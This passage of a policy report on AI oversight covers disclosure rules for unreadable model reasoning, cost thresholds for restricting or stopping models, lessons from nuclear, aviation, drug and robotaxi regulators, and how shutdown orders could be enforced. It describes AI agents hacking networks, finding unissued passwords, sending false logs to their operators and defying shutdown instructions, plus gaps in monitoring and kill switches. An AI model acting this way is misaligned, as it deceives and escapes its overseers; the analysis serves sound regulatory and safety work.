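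6. Outcomes: officials could accept the design, ask for more information, or set special conditions such as extra tests or a readable log. They would refer a serious danger to whoever had the power to restrict the model.
7. Penalty for concealment: a developer that made an honest mistake and kept records would have to correct it. Officials could fine one that knowingly hid a reportable feature up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, the rate in the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and an executive who knowingly signed a false notice would be personally liable.

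A hypothetical company, Northfield, notifies the government that it wants its payroll agents to share a memory stored as internal numbers rather than text. Officials see that Northfield's weekly monitoring depends on reading the agents' messages, most of which the shared memory would replace. They let the company proceed if it keeps a readable record of what goes into the memory and tests the agents as a group. Northfield would have to show that the record is accurate, which might be harder than building the memory.

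### Trade secrets

Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share architectural information with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes this in its audit of three leading developers and proposes limiting access to qualified third parties, such as governments and evaluators who work inside the companies. The worry about leaks is fair because, although looped transformers are public knowledge, a rival would still learn a lot from hearing that OpenAI had made one work at Astra's scale.

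Officials can reduce the danger by asking for less information. Redwood Research proposes reporting "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of computation that a model can perform without writing anything readable. Companies could express it as a multiple of the figure for a public model, as Pachocki did informally with GPT-4. Outside evaluators could check the figure without seeing the architecture by interviewing staff, who would also be free to contact them about false claims. In the EU, recipients of companies' documentation are already legally required to keep trade secrets confidential and protect them with adequate cybersecurity, as the Code's transparency chapter notes (European Commission, 2025). Keeping information from the government doesn't guarantee secrecy either, since Astra's secret leaked from someone familiar with its development.

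Publishing models' raw reasoning could also make it less truthful, because companies might train models to produce reasoning that looks good to the public. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declines to recommend publication. Confidential access for officials gives companies less reason to train models this way.

### Vague triggers and ordinary research

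The FAA can identify "novel or unusual" designs because it has detailed standards to compare them with, but AI has no similar standards. A rule that named looped transformers would cover tiny models like Nanbeige and miss whatever engineers invented next. It would also miss the text diffusion model examined in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which refines a passage as a whole instead of writing it word by word, as ordinary models do. A better reporting trigger would be a design's effect on monitoring, measured where possible.

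Opaque serial depth helps, but it would not detect the filler-text trick or fully capture communication between models. Redwood suggests also comparing how much a change improves a model's abilities without written reasoning with how much it improves them overall. A disproportionate rise in abilities without written reasoning would trigger a report, whatever the cause. Astra might well have triggered one, since the UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of task it could do without written reasoning had grown about tenfold. No comparable number exists for a new kind of memory, so officials would have to publish examples and answer companies' questions. Companies would still misjudge some cases, as Southern California Edison seems to have done.

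A trigger should also allow for better monitoring methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated a Claude model's internal numbers into text and found cases in which those numbers represented the model as being under evaluation but its output did not mention this. If such methods become reliable, unreadable notes will matter less, but they are not reliable yet. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether monitors could detect a model's reliance on a hint when its reasoning took place in internal numbers. Monitors trained on text translations of that reasoning matched the best available method on mathematics but not on question answering. Officials could accept a translation method as a condition if the developer showed that it worked for the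 task in question.

How much the duty burdens research depends mostly on which models it covers. Engineers test many designs on small models and abandon most of them, and a notice for each would waste everyone's time. The near-frontier limit exempts this work and nearly all university research. The duty would still cover a large prototype that a company never meant to release. Redwood defends this by arguing that a company loses less if it abandons a design early in development. Companies could record lesser changes in a log and summarise them every six months, much as nuclear plants do every two years.

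The government's capacity to review notices may be the tighter limit. In 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for monitoring frontier developments and asked for a unit to do it. Without one, a company could file an accurate notice, wait 30 days and go ahead with a design that no official understood.

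## Investigate, restrict or stop: what other industries show

An official who receives a notice about a strange design or a report of a break-in seldom knows at first whether the system is dangerous. An inquiry may provide the answer, but the official has to decide what the system is allowed to do in the meantime.

### A worked example

Suppose Northfield's model is now worth $20 million a day to the company and its customers. Officials suspect that the model has a fault that would let it spread from one customer's network to another. They need 30 days to find out whether the fault is real. If it is, it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion loss in that time. Otherwise, the model is harmless.

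Officials could let the model run, stop it, or restrict it by blocking its access to outside networks. The restriction would reduce the model's benefit by 40 per cent and the danger by 80 per cent.

Let p be the probability that the fault is real. The expected costs over the 30 days, in millions of dollars, are:

- Run: 5,000p, because 10 per cent of $50 billion is $5,000 million.
- Restrict: 240 + 1,000p. The model's benefit over 30 days is $600 million, of which the restriction costs 40 per cent, and a fifth of the danger remains.
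- Stop: 600, whatever p is.

| Probability that the fault is real | Run | Restrict | Stop | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 260 | 600 | Run |
| 6% | 300 | 300 | 600 | Run or restrict |
| 20% | 1,000 | 440 | 600 | Restrict |
| 36% | 1,800 | 600 | 600 | Restrict or stop |
| 50% | 2,500 | 740 | 600 | Stop |

Letting the model run and restricting it cost the same when 5,000p = 240 + 1,000p, or p = 6 per cent. Restricting it and stopping it cost the same when 240 + 1,000p = 600, or p = 36 per cent. Officials should therefore let the model run if p is below 6 per cent, restrict it if p is between 6 and 36 per cent, and stop it if p is above 36 per cent.

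These limits depend heavily on the size of the possible loss. If the loss were $500 billion, the limits would fall to 0.6 per cent and 3.6 per cent, so officials who thought the fault was 5 per cent likely to be real would stop the model instead of leaving it alone. People who agree about the evidence can therefore reach different decisions about a shutdown because some have a worse accident in mind.

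In this kind of calculation, a restriction can be the best choice only if it also removes a larger share of the danger than of the benefit. If it removed only 30 per cent of the danger, it would cost 240 + 3,500p and would never be the cheapest choice. Officials should then let the model run if p is below 12 per cent and stop it if p is above that. A cap on the number of customers might reduce the danger and the benefit by the same share, in which case either running or stopping the model would be at least as good.

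A faster inquiry reduces the cost of a mistake but doesn't change which choice is best. If the inquiry took three days and the chance of the loss fell proportionally, to 1 per cent, every cost would fall by nine-tenths and the limits would stay the same.

Sensible officials will also order many shutdowns that turn out to be unnecessary. If they stop models that have a 40 per cent chance of a fault, six in ten of those models will be harmless. With the $500 billion loss, they should stop a model at 4 per cent, and 24 out of 25 such orders would be false alarms. A regulator would have trouble defending that record to a legislature, even if every order had been right on the evidence at the time.

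### What the calculation omits

Nobody would know p in a real case. The estimate of the benefit would come largely from the company, and the estimate of the loss would be little better than a guess. Officials can still try a range of values, and they don't need precise estimates if restriction is the best option across the plausible range.

The calculation also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a certain loss of $500 million. Many people would reasonably pay more to avoid the first, especially if the loss included deaths or irreparable damage. The calculation also leaves out who would bear the loss. Northfield would keep much of the benefit of running its model, while strangers on other networks would bear most of the danger.

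It also assumes that the inquiry takes equally long whatever officials choose, but some faults appear only while a system is running, and others only when somebody stops it and inspects it. Finally, the choice affects later cases. If every honest report led to a shutdown, companies would report less, a problem that aviation's reporting schemes try to avoid.

### Davis-Besse: proof that required a shutdown

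At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could get the evidence it wanted only by stopping the reactor. In August 2001 the NRC asked owners of reactors of this type to look for cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A badly cracked nozzle could shoot out of the lid and let cooling water escape. Owners had until 31 December to inspect the nozzles or explain why it was safe to wait. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

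The NRC had good reasons to worry about Davis-Besse, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and three had the kind of crack that could eject a nozzle. FirstEnergy had not recently examined all of the plant's nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that a leak was likely. A leak would have broken the plant's operating rules. But the NRC faced what the GAO called a Catch-22, because it believed it needed direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown on that ground, and it could not get the proof without a shutdown.

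NRC staff then drafted an order that would have shut down the reactor by 31 December on a different ground, that the plant might be hazardous. In late November they told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days.

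The NRC chose to restrict the plant, but the restriction was weak. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing" because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. Staff thought the operator would make a real difference, but later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

The NRC's own risk estimate did not clearly support the delay either. The agency put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious leak at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. The risk of core damage from a nozzle failure was therefore about 1 in 18,500 a year. The NRC would generally refuse a licence change that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk of core damage. Officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it would last only seven weeks.

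FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002 as agreed. In March, workers found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the lid's six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had started to bulge. Its designers had not meant it to hold back the pressure. No radioactive material escaped.

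The NRC (2004) later calculated that the plant had run a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before the discovery, more than a hundred times the annual figure officials had used in 2001. The damaged lid accounted for much of the difference, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the later one also includes previously unknown faults in the emergency cooling system.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, rejected this on behalf of the commissioners. He said the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern in the extra weeks, had correctly predicted the size and type of the cracks, and had not known about the corrosion. GAO could not settle the dispute because the NRC had kept no proper record of its reasons.

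Meserve had a fair point about the cracks, but the corrosion is harder to excuse. French plants had already found the problem. In an internal memo of 1994, NRC staff recognised that a leak could corrode the lid but judged that the damage would take at least six years to threaten the lid, and the 2001 estimate left corrosion out.

FirstEnergy had also misled the regulator. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to keep the plant running. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained from the delay. That basis is sensible because a smaller penalty would have left the company better off for lying.

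The plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) explains that before reopening the plant, FirstEnergy had to identify the cause, check the rest of the cooling system for similar damage and fit a sound lid, which came from a cancelled plant in Michigan. A special panel kept a public checklist of everything the company had to fix. After the restart, the company had to pay for yearly independent assessments for five years, including of its safety culture. It also had to inspect key parts again between refuellings. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC reviewed 20 assessments and found in September 2009 that the company had met the conditions.

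GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. The NRC disagreed at first but later wrote a procedure. The NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020) suggests considering immediate action if a problem raises the chance of core damage to about 1 in 1,000 a year. It also warns officials about common errors of judgment, such as favouring the status quo.

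The numerical threshold alone would not have led officials to act at Davis-Besse, because the 2001 estimate was far below it. Since a threshold is only useful if the estimate is accurate, the procedure also lets officials act when several layers of protection have weakened, whatever the estimate.

### The 737 MAX: a second crash in five months

The extra weeks at Davis-Besse passed without an accident. The FAA took a similar chance with Boeing's 737 MAX and was less fortunate.

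The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down if that sensor showed the aircraft climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to work at low speeds and gave it much more power to move the tail, but important FAA officials did not know this when the agency certified the aircraft in March 2017. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had not shared critical changes to the software and had presented it as a modification of an existing system, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

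On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA could have grounded the MAX, or let it fly only with pilots who had practised the emergency in a simulator. It chose the milder measure of ordering airlines, in early November, to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. The order did not name MCAS. Boeing began work on new software.

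In December the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. That estimate covered thousands of aircraft over several decades, but only a few hundred were flying at the time. It implied perhaps a 1 or 2 per cent chance of another crash during the months Boeing expected to need for the fix. Since grounding would cost billions of dollars, a calculation like the one for Northfield could easily have favoured letting the MAX keep flying.

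The main problem was the estimate, which assumed that about 99 in 100 flight crews would respond correctly, even though the Lion Air crew had faced several alarms at once. It also seems to have given too little weight to the crash itself, which happened only 17 months after the MAX entered service. When a new system fails badly so early, officials should suspect that their model of it is wrong, and a calculation based on that model will not correct the error.

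An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after the same software misfired, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators followed. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes. It had asked for stronger proof than other regulators did, even though only the FAA had its own risk estimate.

The congressional investigators wrote that after the first crash, Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety", as Good Morning America reported. They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The investigators worked for the committee's Democratic majority and wrote with hindsight, but the FAA had its estimate three months before the second crash,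 so this criticism does not depend on hindsight alone.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the certification rules. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) took this as evidence that the rules were flawed. The FAA can ground an unsafe aircraft even if the manufacturer broke no rule. The EU's procedure for interim measures on AI models requires officials to find an apparent breach first, which could delay them when a dangerous model appears to comply with the rules.

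The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. Boeing had to change the software so that it compared two sensors and could not push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots had to train in a simulator, and airlines had to check each aircraft before it carried passengers again. The FAA also took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX from Boeing. This made sense because officials had trusted the company too much the first time.

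### Clinical holds: stopping all or part of a drug trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can formally restrict human testing of an experimental drug without stopping all of it. A partial clinical hold stops only some of the testing, such as the use of a high dose or the enrolment of new patients. A full hold stops all the human testing that a company has proposed or begun under an application. The FDA can impose either type of hold by telephone and must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days.

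The FDA can put a drug trial on hold if patients face "an unreasonable and significant risk", or if the company has not supplied enough information for the agency to assess the risk. The second ground would have resolved the Catch-22 at Davis-Besse, because it makes the company responsible for supplying the evidence. It is easier to justify for a drug trial, where the company is asking to expose people to something unproven, than for a plant that has been supplying electricity for years. A frontier model before release is closer to the drug trial than to the plant.

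In July 2017 the FDA halted two trials that added Merck's cancer drug Keytruda to standard treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In one trial, 29 patients given Keytruda had died, compared with 21 in a similarly sized group given only the standard treatment. In the other, the figures were 19 and 9. Neither difference alone would have passed the usual statistical test, but the FDA judged that the risks outweighed any likely benefit.

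The FDA put a partial hold on a third myeloma trial, which ended treatment only for the patients taking a similar combination, and doctors kept prescribing Keytruda for the cancers it was already approved to treat. The restriction removed the danger officials had evidence of and preserved most of the drug's benefit. Officials could be this precise because the trials had comparison groups and an independent committee that watched the results as they came in. The committee's concerns had led Merck to stop enrolling patients a few weeks before the hold.

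The two myeloma trials never resumed treatment with Keytruda. To resume a trial, a company must answer the FDA's concerns, and the FDA has 30 days from a complete answer to decide. The deadline protects companies from officials who never reply, but it does not ensure that the FDA's decision is right, as a case from 2016 illustrates.

Juno Therapeutics was testing a leukaemia treatment made from patients' own immune cells when three patients died of swelling in the brain. The FDA put the trial on hold in early July. Juno blamed a chemotherapy drug it had recently added to prepare patients for the treatment, and proposed to continue without the drug. The FDA agreed within a week. In November two more patients developed the same swelling and died. Juno itself halted the trial and abandoned the treatment the following year.

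The FDA had reason to move quickly, since the patients had advanced leukaemia and few alternatives. But it accepted a plausible explanation before anyone had tested it. Anthropic's first explanation of its models' break-ins in 2026 also turned out to be incomplete. Before an AI developer restarts a model, officials could ask the developer to reproduce the fault, apply the repair and show that the fault is gone. If the developer can't reproduce the fault, officials should probably lift the restriction in stages.

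### Cruise: a suspension after a missing piece of video

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In August 2023, after one of the taxis collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during an investigation, with no more than 50 cars running by day and 150 at night. Cruise agreed. The limit was quick to impose and easy to check, but it probably reduced the danger and the benefit by about the same proportion, because the remaining cars ran the same software.

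On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV says Cruise's video ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials but had internet trouble, and that they did not mention the dragging aloud.

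On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and test cars without a driver, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. It left in place a separate permit for testing with a human at the wheel, so Cruise could keep collecting evidence with somebody ready to brake. A complete ban would have made it harder for the company to show that a repair worked.

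Cruise stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change the software. It told federal regulators that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver. The DMV might have accepted a software repair and a smaller fleet if it had trusted those figures, but they came from the company, and officials had just found that they could not rely on its account of the crash.

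The DMV set no end date for the suspension and said it would not restore the permits until Cruise had completed a list of steps to the agency's satisfaction. Cruise went back to testing with human drivers in 2024 but never regained the driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. An open-ended suspension gives officials time to insist on good evidence, but it can also put a company that is losing money out of business. It would be useful to add a deadline for officials to answer the company, as the FDA has.

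FirstEnergy, Boeing and Cruise all failed to give officials information they needed. Officials can't ignore a company's own figures, because they are often the best available. But a company that hides one fault may be hiding others, so officials who discover concealment should raise their estimate of p. They also have good reason to require outside tests before the system returns to full use.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

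The four regulators knew what they were stopping. Davis-Besse had one reactor, and fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were flying in March 2019, each with a known operator. Copies of an AI model, however, may be running on machines that no official can find. In the Northfield example, suppose a tenth of the danger remained in such copies after an order to stop. Stopping would then cost 600 + 500p, and it would be better than restriction only if p were above 72 per cent, up from 36. If officials expect a shutdown order to work badly, they have more reason to act before copies spread, because they can rely less on the order afterwards.

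AI systems can also do harm much faster. The NRC and FirstEnergy negotiated for months, and the DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits. The attack on Hugging Face was over in five days. Officials may have to decide within hours whether to investigate, restrict or stop an AI system, with almost none of the evidence these regulators had.

However, a developer can often switch an AI model back on in minutes or move customers to an earlier version, while a reactor or a grounded fleet takes much longer to return to service. In the Northfield example, a two-day stop would cost $40 million, a fifteenth of the cost of stopping for the whole inquiry. Officials could order a short stop, use it to collect the most important logs, and then reconsider. The order would need to expire unless they gave reasons for renewing it, since an official may find it safer never to lift it.

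The lack of agreed failure rates is a more serious difficulty. The NRC had decades of experience with reactors and still produced an estimate that now looks far too low. AI regulators have less experience to draw on. Northfield's model searched for passwords in six of 200 test runs, which suggests a true rate between about 1 and 6 per cent. But that is the rate of one behaviour on one task, and officials have no standard method for using it to estimate how likely the model is to cause a $50 billion loss.

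Officials could instead restrict a model based on events they can observe, without estimating p. The model might enter an outside system without permission or break a condition officials had set, or its developer might be unable to produce the logs. The FDA's rule about insufficient information works this way. An AI version would have to name the logs and tests a developer must supply. If it demanded a complete explanation of a model's behavior, it would stop every frontier model, because nobody can yet fully explain how one behaves.

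Many services may depend on the same AI model. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, airlines cancelled flights and kept older aircraft in service. When Cruise's robotaxis stopped running, passengers could take another taxi. Stopping a model used for payrolls, hospital records and network security could disrupt all three, and some customers might not know which model their software uses.

Suppose this disruption doubled the cost of stopping Northfield's model, from $600 million to $1.2 billion, while the cost of restricting it stayed the same. Stopping would be the best choice only if officials were at least 96 per cent sure that the fault was real. A company whose customers have no alternative would then be very hard to stop, however suspiciously its model behaved. Requiring hospitals and other essential services to keep a tested backup would cost money every year, even when nothing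 went wrong, but it would let officials act on weaker evidence.

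## Can a shutdown order be carried out?

Even when officials are sure that a system must stop, they need someone to stop it. If Northfield's model runs only on Northfield's computers, a phone call to the company may be enough. Stopping the model gets harder as other companies get copies, and officials won't know whom to contact about a copy if nobody knows where it is running.

### The developer's own computers

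A shutdown order is easiest to carry out when the model runs on the developer's computers and customers send requests to it there. To obey, the developer stops taking requests, ends the jobs already running and cancels the passwords and digital keys that the model's agents use. It can keep the weights on disk for investigators. This worked in June 2026, when Anthropic obeyed the government's export-control order.

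The speed of a shutdown is less certain. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI said that restoring the previous version for all users took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. A shutdown should be quicker because the developer doesn't have to bring a replacement into service, but one that has never practised a shutdown might take far longer than officials expect.

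Stopping the model also doesn't undo what it has already done. An agent may have left a program running on somebody else's server, or posted stolen passwords where others can use them. Northfield would have to tell its customer's supplier what the model had touched, so that the supplier could clean its own machines.

### Copies at cloud companies

Large developers also sell their models through cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Carrying out an order to the developer may then depend on the cloud company's engineers, and the AI Kill Switch Act's emergency orders might not cover them. Legislators could let officials order the cloud company directly, or require developers to include a duty to stop running the model in every hosting contract.

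Software companies already sell narrower switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a part of Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. In Northfield's first break-in, officials could have used such a switch to stop the payroll agents at one customer and leave the rest running. But the switch can cancel only the credentials it has a record of, and Northfield's model had found a password that nobody had given it.

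### Copies on customers' machines

Some customers run a model themselves, often to keep their data secret. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and could not see what the model was doing there, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic had a motive to argue this, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. But at an earlier hearing the government's lawyer, who had reason to contradict the company, did not dispute that it could not alter Claude or cut off access on government systems, according to S&P Global. The government said an audit was still under way.

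An army has good reason to want tools that its supplier can't switch off. But if a regulator orders the developer to shut down such tools, nothing happens until each customer acts. A developer could ship private copies that stop working unless they receive a new permission every day. Withholding that permission would stop the copies even if customers forgot or ignored the order, though a skilled customer who holds the weights could probably remove the check.

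### The Brown University paper on cutting the power

If neither the developer nor the customer stops a system, officials might try to cut off its electricity. Colgan and colleagues examined this option for the United States in an October 2026 Brown University white paper. They make it the last of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
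|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
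| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force networks to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

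The paper considers a "middle-range scenario" in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that officials can identify. It argues that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency.

In one example, a medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The firm runs it in a colocation centre, a building where many companies rent space for their computers. The licence gives the original developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It extorts money disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

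Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court, and the grid would be "at best a weak backstop". The paper identifies five ways a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty finding the machines that run the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

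The first legal difficulty is that authority over electricity is divided. A federal commission regulates long-distance transmission and wholesale electricity, while the states regulate sales to final customers, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Federal emergency powers exist mainly to keep electricity flowing. The Energy Department has generally used them to let power stations run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps, according to Spotlight PA (2026). *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has also used emergency authority to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants.

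An emergency order in October 2026 authorised an electricity distributor to direct large customers to their backup supplies, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). This came closer to what a shutdown would need, but it only helps in a shortage, because the computers keep running on backup power.

A 2025 Texas law requires new data centres that connect to the grid to install a switch that can cut their power in an emergency, The Spokesman-Review reports. Legislators were worried about electricity shortages, so it is doubtful whether officials could use the switch against a dangerous AI system.

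The court route may be quicker than it sounds, because a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing the other side, if the harm is urgent enough. But officials would need to know which building to name and which law entitled them to the order. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) adds that an agent might copy itself during the delay. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power would probably fail against a system that could move before officials found it and issued an order.

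### Backup power in Virginia

The Brown paper cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, had three large events of this kind between July 2024 and July 2026.

In the biggest such incident, on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure knocked out a high-voltage line. Data centres using about 3,800 megawatts switched from the grid to their own generators, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. That was nearly 4 per cent of the electricity PJM was supplying. PJM brought supply and demand back within its normal limits in nine minutes, so the grid could probably withstand the sudden loss of a single site.

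Data centres can disconnect from the grid without the utility cutting them off. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, the body that sets American grid reliability standards, explains how this happened on 10 July 2024. When the voltage drops, a data centre's batteries take over instantly and last long enough to start a generator. Some centres also switch to backup power after about three disturbances in a minute, and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. In the 2024 event, centres using about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

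None of these events involved a deliberate power cut lasting days. Generators eventually run out of fuel, but many sites store enough for a day or more, and at the speed of the Hugging Face attack, even one day could matter a great deal. To stop the computers sooner, officials would have to make the operator turn off its generators too, and an operator willing to do that could switch off the computers instead.

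Some data centres may never use the grid, so a utility could not shut them down by disconnecting them. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site that Amazon is reportedly developing in West Texas, and one of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft is developing nearby with Chevron.

Colgan and colleagues call their paper "a diagnosis rather than a proposal" and set out a research agenda instead of recommending reforms. Their findings suggest, however, that legislators should focus less on electricity law and more on a fast way to order the data centre's operator to act. The operator can switch off one tenant's machines, whereas a power cut would also affect every other company in the building.

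### Downloadable weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the copies. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, which can be downloaded in under two hours over a one-gigabit internet connection. Copies could therefore spread before officials issued a shutdown order. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded more than one billion times. That count includes repeat downloads and modified versions, but a regulator still could not contact most of the people involved.

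An order could still reduce the number of running copies. The largest open models need expensive servers, and many people use them through commercial hosts that officials can find. If those hosts stopped offering the models, casual users would lose access, but a determined criminal could rent or buy the hardware, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that can run a system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that can produce one.

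Officials might instead control the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would need a valid licence to run, according to Axios. A regulator could then refuse to renew the licence of anyone who ran a forbidden model. This would not affect chips already in use, and officials would still have to find out who was running forbidden models.

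### A system nobody can find

A shutdown order can fail if nobody knows where the model is running, even when the developer is willing to obey. OpenAI could have stopped the models that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody knew to ask it to until the attack was over.

The problem would be much worse if a system had spread copies of itself around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools built to fight the rogue system. The first two would also disable services that people need to stay alive. These are options for a government facing a catastrophe, and no sensible shutdown law would give a regulator the power to use them.

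### What a shutdown capability needs

A developer can't stop copies of a model that it has lost track of, so it needs an inventory of every running copy, including those on research machines. The inventory should record who controls each machine and how to reach that person at night. In August 2012, the American stock-trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began sending unintended orders. Engineers misdiagnosed the fault and removed the new software from the seven good servers, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

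An agent's access should expire by default. If its keys last only a few hours unless the developer renews them, the keys held by a forgotten copy will stop working even if nobody finds it. Some AI models have defied explicit instructions in experiments, including instructions to shut down (Fortune, 2026), so the controls should work without the model's cooperation.

The procedure must also specify who may use the switch. OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue in June 2026. A written rule could have listed the signs that required a stop and authorized them to act without waiting for an executive. Attackers might also try to use the switch, and the Washington Examiner article opposes a legal requirement partly because of cybersecurity. This risk is a good reason to keep the controls off any network the model can reach and to require two people to approve a complete shutdown.

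Customers need their own plan for a shutdown. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. A hospital, for example, should know which of its systems use a model, what would replace the model and how long the change would take. The developer should know which customers to warn first.

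### Drills

In October 2026 AI companies were reportedly running scenarios of a runaway AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Talking through a scenario can expose confusion about who decides, but it can't show how long the computers take to stop. American nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise every two years, which federal officials evaluate. An AI regulator could ask for similar exercises more often, because developers move their models between data centres much more frequently than nuclear operators rebuild reactors.

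Suppose an auditor arrives at Northfield without warning and asks it to stop one version of the payroll model. The auditor has accounts with Northfield, two cloud companies and several private customers, and sends each copy a harmless request every minute. Northfield's own copies stop answering after four minutes. The first cloud company takes 20 minutes. The second takes six hours because the contact on Northfield's list has left. Of 40 customers with private copies, 37 confirm that they have stopped and three never reply.

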